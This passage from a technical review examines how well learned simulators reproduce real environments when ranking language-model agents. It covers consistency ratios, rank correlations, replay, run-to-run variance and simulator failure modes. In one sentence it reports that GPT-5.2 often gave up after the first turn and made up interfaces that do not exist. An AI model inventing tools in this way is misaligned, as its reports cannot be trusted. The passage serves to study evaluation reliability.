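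Kappa doesn't show whether a simulator is too lenient or too strict, because it stays the same if every false positive becomes a false negative and vice versa. It is also hard to say what value is good enough. Many papers call a kappa above 0.61 "substantial", following a scale from behavioural science. Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity* that this scale has no special authority in AI evaluation. Caban does consider kappa the right statistic when two fixed raters put every item into categories. A simulator and a real environment that each pass or fail every task fit this description.

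Caban also warns that raters can agree with each other even when the input they judge is distorted, as when a simulated log is false. Kappa therefore measures the simulator's accuracy only if one of the two verdicts comes from the real environment.

### Replaying the agent's actions

The measures so far compare an agent's simulated run with its separate real run. The ratio of replay success to real success, given above for the simulators in *From Word to World*, has the name consistency ratio:

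$$CR = \frac{Q}{R} = \frac{\text{replay success rate}}{\text{real success rate}}$$

The consistency ratio does not include the simulated success rate, so a high ratio is no evidence that the simulated score is right. In one WebShop test by Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B solved 29 of 200 tasks in the real environment and 55 in the simulator, and 24 of its simulated runs succeeded when replayed in the real environment. The consistency ratio is 24/29, or 0.83, even though the simulated success rate was nearly twice the real one.

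To measure how well simulated successes hold up, the tester has to divide *Q* by the simulated success rate *S* instead, which here gives 24/55, or 0.44. Some accounts confuse the two ratios. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, by Li and colleagues, describes the consistency ratio as the fraction of successes in the world model that also succeed in the real environment, which is close to *Q*/*S*. Confusing the ratios can make a simulator look better or worse than it is. When GPT-5 shopped in the simulator of *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues measured success rates of 51% in the real environment, 33% in the simulator and 31% on replay, so *Q*/*R* is 0.61 and *Q*/*S* is 0.94. Nearly as many runs succeeded on replay as in the simulator, but the agent succeeded much less often in the simulator than in the real store.

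Even *Q*/*S* is not exactly the share of simulated successes that hold up, because a replay can succeed where the simulator declared a failure. In ScienceWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a higher success rate on replay (58%) than in the simulator (46%), and no share can exceed 1. The exact share counts only tasks that succeed both times:

$$\frac{\sum_i s_i q_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

The consistency ratio can also exceed 1. Huang and colleagues interpret such values as a sign that the simulator is too optimistic, not that it improves the agent. Chance may sometimes explain them, particularly for weak agents. GPT-4o-mini had a ratio of 1.27 in ALFWorld because it succeeded on 7.7% of tasks in the real environment and 9.7% on replay. At a real success rate of 90%, the same two-point difference would give a ratio of 1.02.

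A further weakness is that the successes on replay may be on different tasks. Huang and colleagues therefore prefer the pairwise consistency ratio, which considers only the tasks the agent solves in its real run and asks how many of them also succeed on replay:

$$CR_{pw} = \frac{\sum_i r_i q_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

Qwen3-8B solved 29 tasks in the real environment and had 24 successful replays, but only 10 of those replays were on tasks it had solved in the real environment. Its ordinary ratio is therefore 24/29, or 0.83, while its pairwise ratio is 10/29, or 0.34. The pairwise ratio cannot exceed 1, but it ignores every task that the agent fails in the real environment, which are the tasks where false positives occur. It is undefined for an agent with no real successes.

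All replay measures are limited by their fixed list of actions. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, an agent solved 93% of ALFWorld tasks in the real environment and 97% in a simulator that ran on a prompt alone, but only 3% of its simulated runs succeeded on replay. In one run that failed on replay, the simulator had accepted a "put" command that the real game does not support. A live agent would have noticed that nothing happened and could have tried the valid command, "move", but a replay runs the next action on the list. A failed replay therefore shows that the simulator made an error that mattered, but it doesn't show that the agent would have failed in the real environment.

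### Few agents and few tasks

A high rank correlation is weak evidence when there are only a few agents. Five agents can be ranked in 120 orders. One matches the real order exactly, and four differ from it by a swap of two neighbours. Only these five have a rho of 0.9 or more, so a simulator that ranked agents at random would score that well about 4% of the time (5/120). Another five orders have a rho of −0.9 or less, so the exact two-sided p-value for a rho of 0.9, which counts both extremes, is 10/120, or 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With four agents, as in the invented example, even a perfect ranking has a p-value of 2/24, also 0.083.

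Beating a random order is a low bar. If the agents range from a tiny model to a leading one, almost any sensible test will rank them roughly right. Ranking agents whose success rates are a few points apart is harder, and developers usually face that problem when choosing between two versions of the same agent.

The choice of tasks adds uncertainty of its own, because another sample of tasks would have given different success rates. When an agent attempts the same *N* tasks in both settings, the standard error of the gap is approximately

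$$SE(S-R) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{FP+FN}{N} - \left(\frac{FP-FN}{N}\right)^2\right]}$$

The first term in the brackets is the share of wrong verdicts, so errors that cancel in the average still make that average less reliable. In the invented example, Agent C had a gap of zero, but six of its ten verdicts were wrong, so the standard error is 24 points and a 95% interval would reach almost 50 points either way. With the same error rates on 200 tasks, the interval would be about ±11 points, or about ±4 if only 10% of the verdicts were wrong. To get a similar range for rho, a tester can repeatedly draw tasks at random from the test set, with replacement, and rerank the agents each time.

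### A second real run as the ceiling

Unlike the invented agents, real agents can score differently each time they run the same tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their agents ten times on 500 software-repair tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

An agent's results on individual tasks vary far more between runs than its average score does. In *AgentLens* (2026), the overall quality scores from five runs of the same coding agent had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, yet 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agents five times each on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of tasks moved between pass, partial credit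 and fail.

A simulated run should not have to match a real run more closely than a second real run would. If an agent solves task *i* with probability $p_i$, two independent real runs both succeed with probability $p_i^2$ and both fail with probability $(1-p_i)^2$. A tester can estimate what to expect from repeated real runs with a measure called pass^k, the chance that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. With *m* runs, of which $c_i$ succeed on task *i*:

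$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \binom{c_i}{k}\bigg/\binom{m}{k}$$

pass^1 is the average success rate. Two real runs are expected to agree on a share 1 − 2(pass^1 − pass^2) of tasks, and the second run is expected to repeat about pass^2/pass^1 of the first run's successes. The second figure is the natural comparison for the pairwise consistency ratio.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of tasks in each of two real runs and solves 30% of tasks in both. The two runs would agree on 80% of tasks, and the second would repeat 75% of the first one's successes. A simulator that agrees with a real run on 78% of tasks would be nearly as good as another real run. If the agent were so consistent that two real runs agreed on 98% of tasks, the same 78% would be a poor result. For rankings, the tester can likewise calculate rho between two sets of real runs for comparison.

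A simulator can exceed this ceiling, which is the rate at which two real runs agree. If an agent has a 60% chance of succeeding on every task, two real runs agree 52% of the time. A simulator that marked every task as a success would agree with a real run 60% of the time, but would put the agent's success rate at 100%. A simulator that exceeds the ceiling by more than chance would explain may therefore be making the agent look more consistent than it is.

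Huang and colleagues run their agents at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most likely next word, because random sampling could make a simulator look less consistent than it is. But Bjarnason and colleagues found about as much variation between runs at temperature 0 as at normal settings, due to small numerical differences in how the hardware and software run the model. Temperature 0 can also change how well an agent performs. One agent in the Bjarnason study solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0, so a simulator's agreement with the second figure is little evidence of how well it predicts the performance of the agent people would use.

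## Whether the simulator keeps the order of agents

Simulated tests usually put agents in roughly the right order. They most often get the order wrong for agents of similar strength, which are the ones a developer is most likely to need a test to compare. The direct evidence is limited, since each comparison with a real environment covers fewer than ten agents, and some of the published correlations change when recalculated from the success rates reported alongside them.

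### Seven agents in four environments

*From Word to World* reports the fullest test. Li and colleagues ran seven commercial models as agents: five from OpenAI, plus Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each agent attempted tasks in the real ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, TextWorld and WebShop programs, and again in a simulator of each. The rank correlations below are recalculated from the success rates Li and colleagues published for their fine-tuned Qwen simulators.

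| Environment | Average real success | Average simulated success | Mean absolute gap (points) | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 4.1 | 0.96 |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 8.4 | 0.93 |
| ScienceWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 8.5 | 0.68 |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 0.6 | −0.25 |

The ScienceWorld simulator estimates average success more accurately than the WebShop simulator: its estimate is about 3 points too low, compared with 8 for WebShop. But it is much worse at preserving the order of the agents, for reasons visible in their individual scores.

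| Agent | WebShop, real | WebShop, simulated | ScienceWorld, real | ScienceWorld, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 49.0% | 66.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 33.0% | 68.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 17.4% | 35.0% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 21.1% | 56.0% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 12.2% | 43.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 14.9% | 36.8% | 50.0% |
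| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 12.0% |

The typical error per agent is about 8.5 points in both environments. In WebShop, the simulated score is too low for all seven agents, so their order mostly stays the same. In ScienceWorld, the simulated score is 13 points too high for GPT-4-turbo, 17 too low for Gemini and 20 too low for Claude. These errors partly cancel in the average, but they change the ranking. Claude ranks below GPT-4-turbo in the simulator, although its success rate in the real environment is 29 points higher.

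Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model on the same trajectories. Its correlations are 0.93 in ALFWorld, 0.79 in WebShop, 0.96 in ScienceWorld and 0.67 in TextWorld. In ScienceWorld, the Qwen simulator's rho is only 0.68, although the two simulators have nearly identical single-step accuracy (98.60% exact match for Qwen and 98.64% for Llama). In WebShop, the Llama simulator's average success rate, 26.4%, is closer to the real one than the Qwen simulator's, but it preserves the order of agents less well. Single-step accuracy and average success rate would therefore have helped a developer little in choosing the simulator that ranks agents better.

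With only seven agents, the differences between these correlations are uncertain. A random order would have a rho of 0.68 or more 5% to 6% of the time, and a second set of runs might have ranked several agents one place higher or lower.

### How order survives wrong scores

Write each simulated success rate as the real rate plus an error, $S = R + e$. For two agents A and B, the simulated difference is

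$$S_A - S_B = (R_A - R_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

The simulator reverses the order of two agents only if its errors favour the weaker agent by more than the real gap between them. In WebShop, the errors for Claude and GPT-5 are −12 and −18 points. The 6-point difference favours Claude, so its real lead of 10 points grows to 16. In ScienceWorld, the errors for Claude and GPT-4-turbo are −20 and +13 points. The difference of more than 33 points favours GPT-4-turbo, which is enough to reverse Claude's real lead of 29.

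Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, work out when errors should be similar. They study policies trained by reinforcement learning, which are scored by their return, a sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less. At each state and action, the simulator has a residual $b$: its error in the immediate reward plus the effect of its error about what happens next. A policy's total error is its average residual over the situations it gets into. Subtracting one policy's error from another's gives

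$$(J_A - J_B) - (\hat J_A - \hat J_B) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{d_A}[b_A] - \mathbb{E}_{d_B}[b_B]\Big)$$

$J$ is a policy's real return, $\hat J$ is its simulated return, $d$ is the mix of states and actions it encounters in the real environment, and $\gamma$ is the factor, below 1, that discounts later rewards. If the average residual is the same for both policies, the right-hand side is zero, so the simulated difference in return equals the real difference even if both simulated returns are wrong by a large amount.

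Even a single simulator flaw that affects every agent in the same way may not cancel out when agents are compared, because some agents encounter it more often. Suppose a simulated store handles searches well but garbles the page after an agent clicks "back". An agent that buys the first product it opens never encounters the flaw, while an agent that compares several products encounters it on nearly every task. The simulated ranking would then favour the first agent.

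Ariq and Ahmad tested 45 policies on each of two standard control tasks, making a simulated cheetah run and a simulated figure walk. The physics program served as the real environment, and a model trained on 500,000 recorded steps served as the learned simulator. Kendall's tau was 0.96 for the cheetah and 0.80 for the walker, so the simulator put about 98% and 90% of policy pairs in the right order. The walker ranking was fairly accurate even though the best policy scored 171 in the physics program and no policy scored more than 136.5 in the simulator.

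Their analysis also predicts that checkpoints from one training run should be the easiest to rank, because they tend to behave alike. The walker results fit this prediction, with 4.4% of pairs from the same run reversed, compared with 19.1% of pairs from runs with different random seeds. In the cheetah task, however, errors cancelled slightly less within a run than between runs, so a developer comparing versions of one agent can't assume that the simulator's errors will be similar for each version. These policies control simulated bodies and involve no language, so the study is more useful for explaining the pattern in Li and colleagues' results than for predicting how often other language-model agents will be misranked.

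### Agents far apart and agents close together

The equation for $S_A - S_B$ implies that a large real gap between two agents helps preserve their order in the simulator. The results of Li and colleagues allow a rough check. Excluding TextWorld, they provide 126 comparisons (21 pairs of agents in three environments, each with two simulators).

| Real difference between the two agents | Comparisons | Wrong order | Share wrong |
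|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 points | 28 | 9 | 32% |
| 10 to 20 points | 26 | 3 | 12% |
| Over 20 points | 72 | 2 | 3% |

The simulators ordered agents much more accurately when the agents were further apart, though the comparisons overlap because each agent appears in many of them. For agents less than 10 points apart, the simulators gave the right order about two thirds of the time, compared with half by chance. More than half of all comparisons were between agents over 20 points apart, and these easy cases are much of the reason the correlations are high.

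Chance may explain some of the nine reversals in the first row. The simulated WebShop percentages are consistent with runs of about 100 tasks (33.03%, for example, is 36 out of 109). On 100 tasks, a success rate near 25% has a standard error of about 4 points. If the real runs were of similar size, chance could easily have reversed a lead of 3 or 4 points in the real environment.

Very strong and very weak agents raise rho in the same way. In the Qwen simulator of ScienceWorld, GPT-5 comes first and GPT-4o-mini last, as they do in the real environment. Rho is 0.68 across all seven agents but 0.10 without those two. *GAUGE* (2026), which examines language-model judges in tests with simulated users, similarly found that rank correlation fell from 0.93 across 25 agents to 0.51 among the top 11.

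Any correlation should therefore be reported with the spread of the agents' success rates. When *PrimeSim* reports that its simulator ordered eight robot policies perfectly, it helps to know that their success rates ranged from 29% to 85% in LIBERO, the robot simulator used as the reference.

Rank correlation can also mislead when agents tie at the top or bottom of the scale. In TextWorld, five of the seven agents completed every real game, so there was almost no order to preserve. The Qwen simulator gave six agents 100% and GPT-4-turbo 99.42%, which is consistent with one failure in 173 games. That one failure would be enough to rank GPT-4-turbo last in the simulator, although it tied for first in the real environment. Because rho was negative even though the simulator's success rates were off by less than one percentage point on average, the result is a reason to choose harder tasks rather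 than to reject the simulator.

### Published correlations and the scores behind them

Huang and colleagues also ranked agents, from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5, in both WebShop and TextWorld using two simulators: the original from *From Word to World* and a version they trained further. They conclude that both simulators preserve the leaderboard well. Correlations calculated from their published leaderboard, which lists five agents per environment, differ somewhat from the ones they report.

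| Environment and simulator | Reported rho | Rho from the five listed agents |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop, original | 0.946 | 0.97 |
| WebShop, further trained | 0.958 | 0.90 |
| TextWorld, original | 0.846 | 0.78 |
| TextWorld, further trained | 0.898 | 0.97 |

The reported figures probably include agents missing from the list, since Huang and colleagues also ran other sizes of Qwen3. The recalculation still shows roughly how fragile these figures are. On WebShop, further training slightly improves the reported correlation but lowers the recalculated one. The 0.90 reflects a single swap in the ranking, between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which solved 29 and 33 of the 200 real tasks. Because the correlation can depend on a difference of four tasks, a difference of 0.012 between two simulators is meaningless.

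In TextWorld, two of the listed agents solve few or no tasks (0% and 3.5%) and three solve most or all of them (87%, 97% and 100%). The original simulator put the two weak agents in the wrong order and gave all three strong ones 100%, so it ordered no pair correctly within either group. Its rho is still 0.78 because it separates the weak agents from the strong ones, which most developers could have done without a simulator.

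*C-World* reports a correlation of 0.883 between the World Engine and live online services, based on nine models. The paper describes the comparison ranking only as the one obtained from real execution, but it contains two such rankings. The main leaderboard scores each model at the end of the whole task. A separate table scores models after the first turn, which averages 11 to 33 steps and ends before a planning component starts to check progress and send corrections. The table below compares both with the overall simulated ranking.

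| Model | Real, whole task | Real, first turn | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| GLM-4.6V | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| **Rho with the simulated ranking** | **0.60** | **0.88** | |

These correlations are recalculated from the published scores. The squared differences in rank add up to 14 for the first-turn ranking, which gives 0.883 and matches the reported correlation. They add up to 48 for the main leaderboard, which gives 0.60. Without GPT-4o-mini, which ranks last in every column, the two correlations fall to 0.83 and 0.43.

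GPT-5.2 accounts for a third of the disagreement with the main leaderboard. It was the best model after one turn, but *C-World* reports that from the second turn on it often gave up, stopped searching for tools and made up interfaces that don't exist. It ranks third in the simulator. If the simulated runs also lasted only one turn, the 0.88 correlation with the one-turn ranking is the fair comparison, and the World Engine predicts early performance well. A developer who wants to know which agent will finish a long task has only the weaker correlation with the main leaderboard as evidence.

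The order on the main leaderboard is also uncertain. Five of the nine models have overall scores between 4.43 and 4.97 on only 50 tasks, and their order might well change in a second set of real runs. The score also combines answer quality, recovery from errors and planning, so neither correlation is directly about success rates.

### Web agents in a real browser

Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) compared a simulator with an actual browser in a small test in *AdvSim2Real*, a paper mainly about training web agents to resist malicious instructions planted on pages. Before that stage, they trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on ordinary tasks in three rounds. All the training took place in WebWorld-14B, a learned simulator of web pages. They then ran the untrained agent and the three trained versions on 150 form-filling tasks, three times each, in both the simulator and Chromium. A language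 model judged the simulated runs, while a program checked the submitted form in the browser runs.

| Version of the agent | Success in the simulator | Success in the browser |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.9% | 25.6% |
| After round 1 | 78.0% | 31.8% |
| After round 2 | 77.1% | 43.6% |
| After round 3 | 79.3% | 44.4% |

The simulator ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two, which gives a rho of 0.80. With only four agents, that is weak evidence. Round 2 slightly lowered the agent's score in the simulator, but in the browser it brought the largest improvement of the three rounds, almost 12 points. A developer relying on simulated scores might have discarded that version.

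The swap may have happened because the simulator compressed the differences between versions. From worst to best, the scores span 19 points in the browser but only 4 in the simulator. Hashmi and colleagues identify a likely cause, which is that the browser rejects malformed actions that the simulator accepts. This helps the weaker agent more, because the untrained agent made at least one invalid action in 132 of 450 attempts, compared with 67 for the final version. Ordinary variation between runs can reverse differences this small. Rounds 1 and 2 are 0.9 points apart in the simulator, while the three runs of the round 1 version have a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The browser results vary even more, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points for round 1, so the size of the real improvement is also uncertain.

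There is less evidence for terminals, phones and desktop computers. The benchmark in *Qwen-AgentWorld* covers all three, but it grades a simulator's predicted responses, so it does not test whether the simulator ranks agents correctly.

### When there is no real environment to compare with

Some simulated benchmarks cover work for which no public test environment exists. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *OccuBench*, a set of 382 tasks from 100 professional scenarios, such as emergency triage and customs processing, in which a language model generates every tool's responses. They had no real ranking of agents to compare with theirs, so they replaced the simulator with another model and checked whether the order changed. With a capable replacement, 24 of 28 pairs of agents kept their order (86%, a Kendall's tau of 0.71), but a weak replacement changed the order.

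Stronger agents were not reliably better simulators. GPT-5.2 had the highest score as an agent, 79.6%, but produced the worst simulations. A tester who uses the top model on a leaderboard to run the simulation could therefore get an unreliable ranking of agents.

Hu and colleagues take the 86% as confirmation that this kind of evaluation is reliable. It is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on the quirks of one simulator, but weaker evidence that the ranking is right, because two language models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. If both accept a customs declaration that the real system would reject, both will overrate the agents that file such declarations. Many of the agents also have similar scores. Second to fifth place on the main leaderboard range from 72.3% to 69.6%, and with 382 tasks, each rate has a standard error of about 2.3 points.

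### Picking the best agent

A developer often needs to know only which agent is best. Outside TextWorld, the agent that scored highest in the simulators of Li and colleagues was also the best in the real environment in five of six cases. In the sixth, the Llama simulator of ALFWorld ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 above GPT-5, whose real success rate was 9 points higher. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest in the World Engine but came second on the main real leaderboard, with 5.42 against Gemini 3 Pro's 5.87.

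Those choices were between seven or nine agents, some of them clearly weaker than the rest. Choosing among dozens of prompts or checkpoints is riskier, because the candidate with the highest simulated score tends to be both good and lucky in its errors, and a larger pool gives more chances for a large lucky error. Ariq and Ahmad measured this by drawing random groups from their 45 policies and taking the policy with the highest simulated return in each group. As the groups grew from 8 to 32 policies, the chosen walker policy fell further behind the best one available, and the normalised loss rose from 0.047 to 0.083. In the cheetah task, where the simulated order was almost perfect, the loss started tiny and shrank further.

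## Why simulated success differs from real success

A simulator can report too many successes, too few, or about the right number but on the wrong tasks. Most of the evidence on individual tasks concerns the simulators from *From Word to World*. Li and colleagues tested these simulators with seven commercial agents, and Huang and colleagues used a partly different set that included some very weak agents.

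### Successes the agent did not earn

The largest overestimates come from TextWorld. Huang and colleagues ran the tiny Qwen3-0.6B on 200 games. It completed none of them in the real program, but the simulator marked 85 (42.5%) as successes. The larger Qwen3-1.7B completed 7 games in the real program and 75 in the simulator, and 69 of those 75 were false positives. The simulator correctly classified 57.5% of the first agent's games and 65% of the second's. Marking every game as a failure would have been correct for 100% and 96.5%.

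Huang and colleagues suggest that the simulated game is too easy. The simulator may drop a constraint, omit a detail that should block the agent, or produce the text of a completed game before the agent has completed it. They don't count how often each happens. Run lengths give some indication of when the false successes occur. In the real program, all of Qwen3-0.6B's runs reached the 50-step limit. In the simulator, 57.5% did, and the published averages imply that the rest ended after about 18 steps. The much stronger Qwen3-14B needs about 12 steps for a real game, so the simulator typically reported success after the weak agent had played longer than a good agent would need to.

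The training data may be part of the reason. The simulator learned from games played by GPT-4o, which wins about 99% of TextWorld games. Li and colleagues kept the failed games, but there can't have been many, so nearly all the logs contain a victory message.

Fine-tuned simulators do reproduce some constraints. In an ALFWorld task printed by Li and colleagues, an agent has to put a pillow on an armchair. In both the real game and the simulator, it first types an unsupported command and reads that nothing happens. It then asks for help, learns the correct form, and completes the task. Agents often make this kind of mistake, so the logs probably contain many examples of the game's response.

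A lenient simulator is harder to detect with strong agents, because they also succeed at most tasks in the real environment. GPT-4o-mini completed 97.4% of TextWorld games in the real program and 100% in the simulator, but when Li and colleagues replayed its simulated actions in the real game, only 69.4% of the runs succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed every game in both settings, but only 76.3% of its simulated runs succeeded on replay. The simulator's success rates were nearly right for both agents, even though many of the winning runs would have failed in the real game.

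### Runs that never end

In WebShop, simulated runs go wrong differently. The table shows how many runs in the study by Huang and colleagues reached the 50-step limit.

| Agent | WebShop, real | WebShop, simulated | TextWorld, real | TextWorld, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 94.5% | 100% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 85.6% | 96.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 96.0% | 25.5% | 8.5% |
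| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 91.5% | 1.5% | 0% |

These agents averaged 8.5 to 17.3 steps in the real store and 44 to 48 in the simulated one, roughly three to six times as many. A version of the simulator that Huang and colleagues trained further has the same problem, and across both versions 82% to 97% of runs reached the step limit.

The agents also fail for different reasons in the two stores. In the real store, the most common failure for the two weaker agents was buying the wrong product (72.2% for Qwen3-0.6B and 38.9% for Qwen3-1.7B). The two stronger agents usually stopped before buying anything (about 74% for both). In the simulator, at least 98.9% of failures were timeouts. A developer who read only the simulated logs might try to stop the agents from wandering, but the weakest agent needs to check products more carefully and the stronger ones need to finish their purchases.

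Huang and colleagues give two explanations for the timeouts: the simulator does not reproduce the signal that a purchase has ended the episode, and agents get stuck in loops while working through long pages. The agents' behavior can't be the whole cause, because the same agents never reached the limit in the real store.

The success flag may explain the missing signal, since it is 0 for both failed and unfinished tasks. A wrong purchase ends the episode in the real store, but in the simulator the flag stays at 0, as if the agent were still shopping, so the run can continue to the limit. The published figures fit this explanation. For Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o and GPT-5, the simulated success rate and the share of timeouts add up to 99–101%, so nearly every run that ended early counted as a success.

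If so, most runs that time out would have failed anyway, and those timeouts do not lower the success rate. Qwen3-0.6B did slightly worse in the simulated store than in the real one (4.5% against 6.5%), but Qwen3-8B did slightly better (16.5% against 14.5%). The simulated store looks much harder in Li and colleagues' results, where every agent scored lower in it than in the real store.

The gap between simulated and real scores can depend heavily on test conditions. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 18 points lower in the simulator than in the real store. Huang and colleagues used the same version of GPT-5 and the same simulator, and measured 39% in both. Differences in sampling settings or tasks may be responsible. Whatever the cause, a tester can't correct later simulator scores by adding the 18 points from the earlier study.

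### Equal averages, different tasks

GPT-5 solved 78 of the 200 tasks (39%) in the simulated store and 78 in the real one, but the equal scores hide errors that cancel out. The tasks and solutions were not all the same. When Huang and colleagues replayed its simulated actions in the real store, the replays succeeded on 57 of the 78 tasks (73%) that GPT-5 had solved in its real run and failed on the other 21. The replays also succeeded on 14 tasks that GPT-5 had failed in its real run. Huang and colleagues do not report a second real run for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the 21 failures were due to the simulator and how many to chance.

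For Qwen3-32B, the published rates are detailed enough to work out the counts behind the average:

| Qwen3-32B on 200 WebShop tasks | Success in the simulator | Failure in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Success in the real store** | 17 (15 also succeed on replay) | 16 (none succeed on replay) |
| **Failure in the real store** | 21 | 146 |

The agent solved 33 tasks in the real store and 38 in the simulator. Its simulated success rate is therefore only 2.5 percentage points too high, even though 37 verdicts are wrong.

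The 16 false negatives help distinguish between the two explanations for timeouts. In these runs, the agent probably never bought the right product, either because the simulated pages were misleading or because it got stuck in a loop. If it had bought the right product and the simulator had failed to register it, the same clicks would normally have succeeded in the real store, but none of the 16 runs succeeded there.

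Replays succeeded on 14 tasks that the agent had failed in its real run. Those 14 are probably among the simulator's 21 false positives. If so, two thirds of the false positives were workable plans that the agent had not found in the real store.

Huang and colleagues also report how often the simulator's WebShop verdicts agree with the real ones. For three agents they give the real success rate as well, so readers can compare the simulator with one that marks every run as a failure.

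| Agent | Real success | Agreement with the simulator | Agreement if every run fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.5% | 91.0% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.5% | 81.4% | 83.5% |

The simulator does worse than the trivial rule for all three. The figure for Qwen3-8B is doubtful, because the other published counts for that agent imply about 85%, but even 85% is slightly below the baseline. The simulator's verdicts still contain information. Its 38 predicted successes for Qwen3-32B included 17 of the agent's 33 real successes, whereas 38 picked at random would have included about 6. The kappa for this agent is 0.37.

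### What a replay can prove

The table shows the average real, simulated and replay success rates for Li and colleagues' seven agents, along with the range of consistency ratios. The simulators are the fine-tuned Qwen models.

| Environment | Real | Simulated | Replay | Replay ÷ real | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 | 0.87–1.04 |
| ScienceWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 | 0.70–1.07 |
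| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 | 0.71–1.00 |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 | 0.16–0.82 |

The average ratios are calculated from average success rates, so agents with high success rates affect them most. The plain average of the seven WebShop ratios is only 0.59. The lowest ratio is 0.16, for GPT-4o-mini, which succeeded on 6.0% of tasks in the real store and 1.0% on replay.

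TextWorld and WebShop both have ratios below 1, but for different reasons. In TextWorld, the success rate drops by 8 points between the simulator and the replay because some simulated successes don't work in the real game. In WebShop, that drop is less than 2 points, and the ratio is below 1 mostly because agents complete fewer tasks in the simulator than in the real store.

Replay can also reveal successes that the simulator missed. In ScienceWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a higher success rate on replay than in the simulator, so on at least 12% of tasks, its actions completed the real task even though the simulator had not indicated success.

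A successful replay shows that the list of actions completes the task in the real program, but a failed replay is weaker evidence that the agent would fail there, because a fixed list can't adapt when the real site responds differently. Suppose the simulated WebShop results page lists a suitable shirt that the real page does not show. On replay, the click on that shirt and the later clicks on a size and the purchase button do nothing, so the task fails. An agent in the real store might have chosen another suitable shirt.

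Replay can also make an agent look better than it is. Suppose a simulated text game reveals too early that the key is in the trunk. The agent goes straight to the trunk and wins, and the same actions also win the real game. Without the hint, the agent might have searched other places until it ran out of steps. The replay success rate can therefore be higher or lower than the agent's success rate would be if it acted in the real environment.

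Huang and colleagues recommend replay as the definitive check before anyone uses simulated scores to decide on deployment. Replay is a good way to check whether simulated successes are genuine, but measuring the agent's success rate still requires real runs. Replay also requires a real environment that the tester can reset to the same starting state, which is easy with a benchmark program but often impossible with a live website.

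### A broken connection between two rooms

A single wrong reply can turn a success into a failure, as in one TextWorld game that Huang and colleagues describe in full. The task is to put a lettuce on a stove, and the shortest solution takes eight steps. In the real game, Qwen3-8B opened a trunk, took a key from it, unlocked and opened a door, and went east into the kitchen. There it opened the refrigerator, took the lettuce and put it on the stove.

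The agent then played the same game in a simulator that Li and colleagues had fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B. Its first seven actions were the same, and the simulator's replies matched the real ones in everything relevant to the task. The agent was in the kitchen with the lettuce, one action away from winning, but this time it went south into the living room. When it tried to go back north, the simulator replied that the agent couldn't go that way. From then on the agent looped between the kitchen and the living room, and when it looked around in the living room, the simulator described the bedroom. The run ended in failure at step 50.

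Huang and colleagues do not explain why the agent went south, but a small difference in wording may have been enough to cause it. The detour should have been harmless, because with a working connection between the rooms, the agent could have returned to the kitchen in one step and finished the game. But the simulator failed to reconstruct the map correctly from earlier messages. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) lists a similar problem, state aliasing, as a common failure mode in which a model treats two different situations as the same because they look alike.

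A single-step test would have scored this simulator well on most of the first nine turns. A replay also would not have shown that the agent can complete the task, because from step 8 onward the agent mostly walked from room to room. Only the separate run in the real environment shows that the simulated failure was false.

### Hidden state

Like the map, a software service's database is hidden state. Liu and colleagues found that a model can update such data incorrectly and still give the correct reply.

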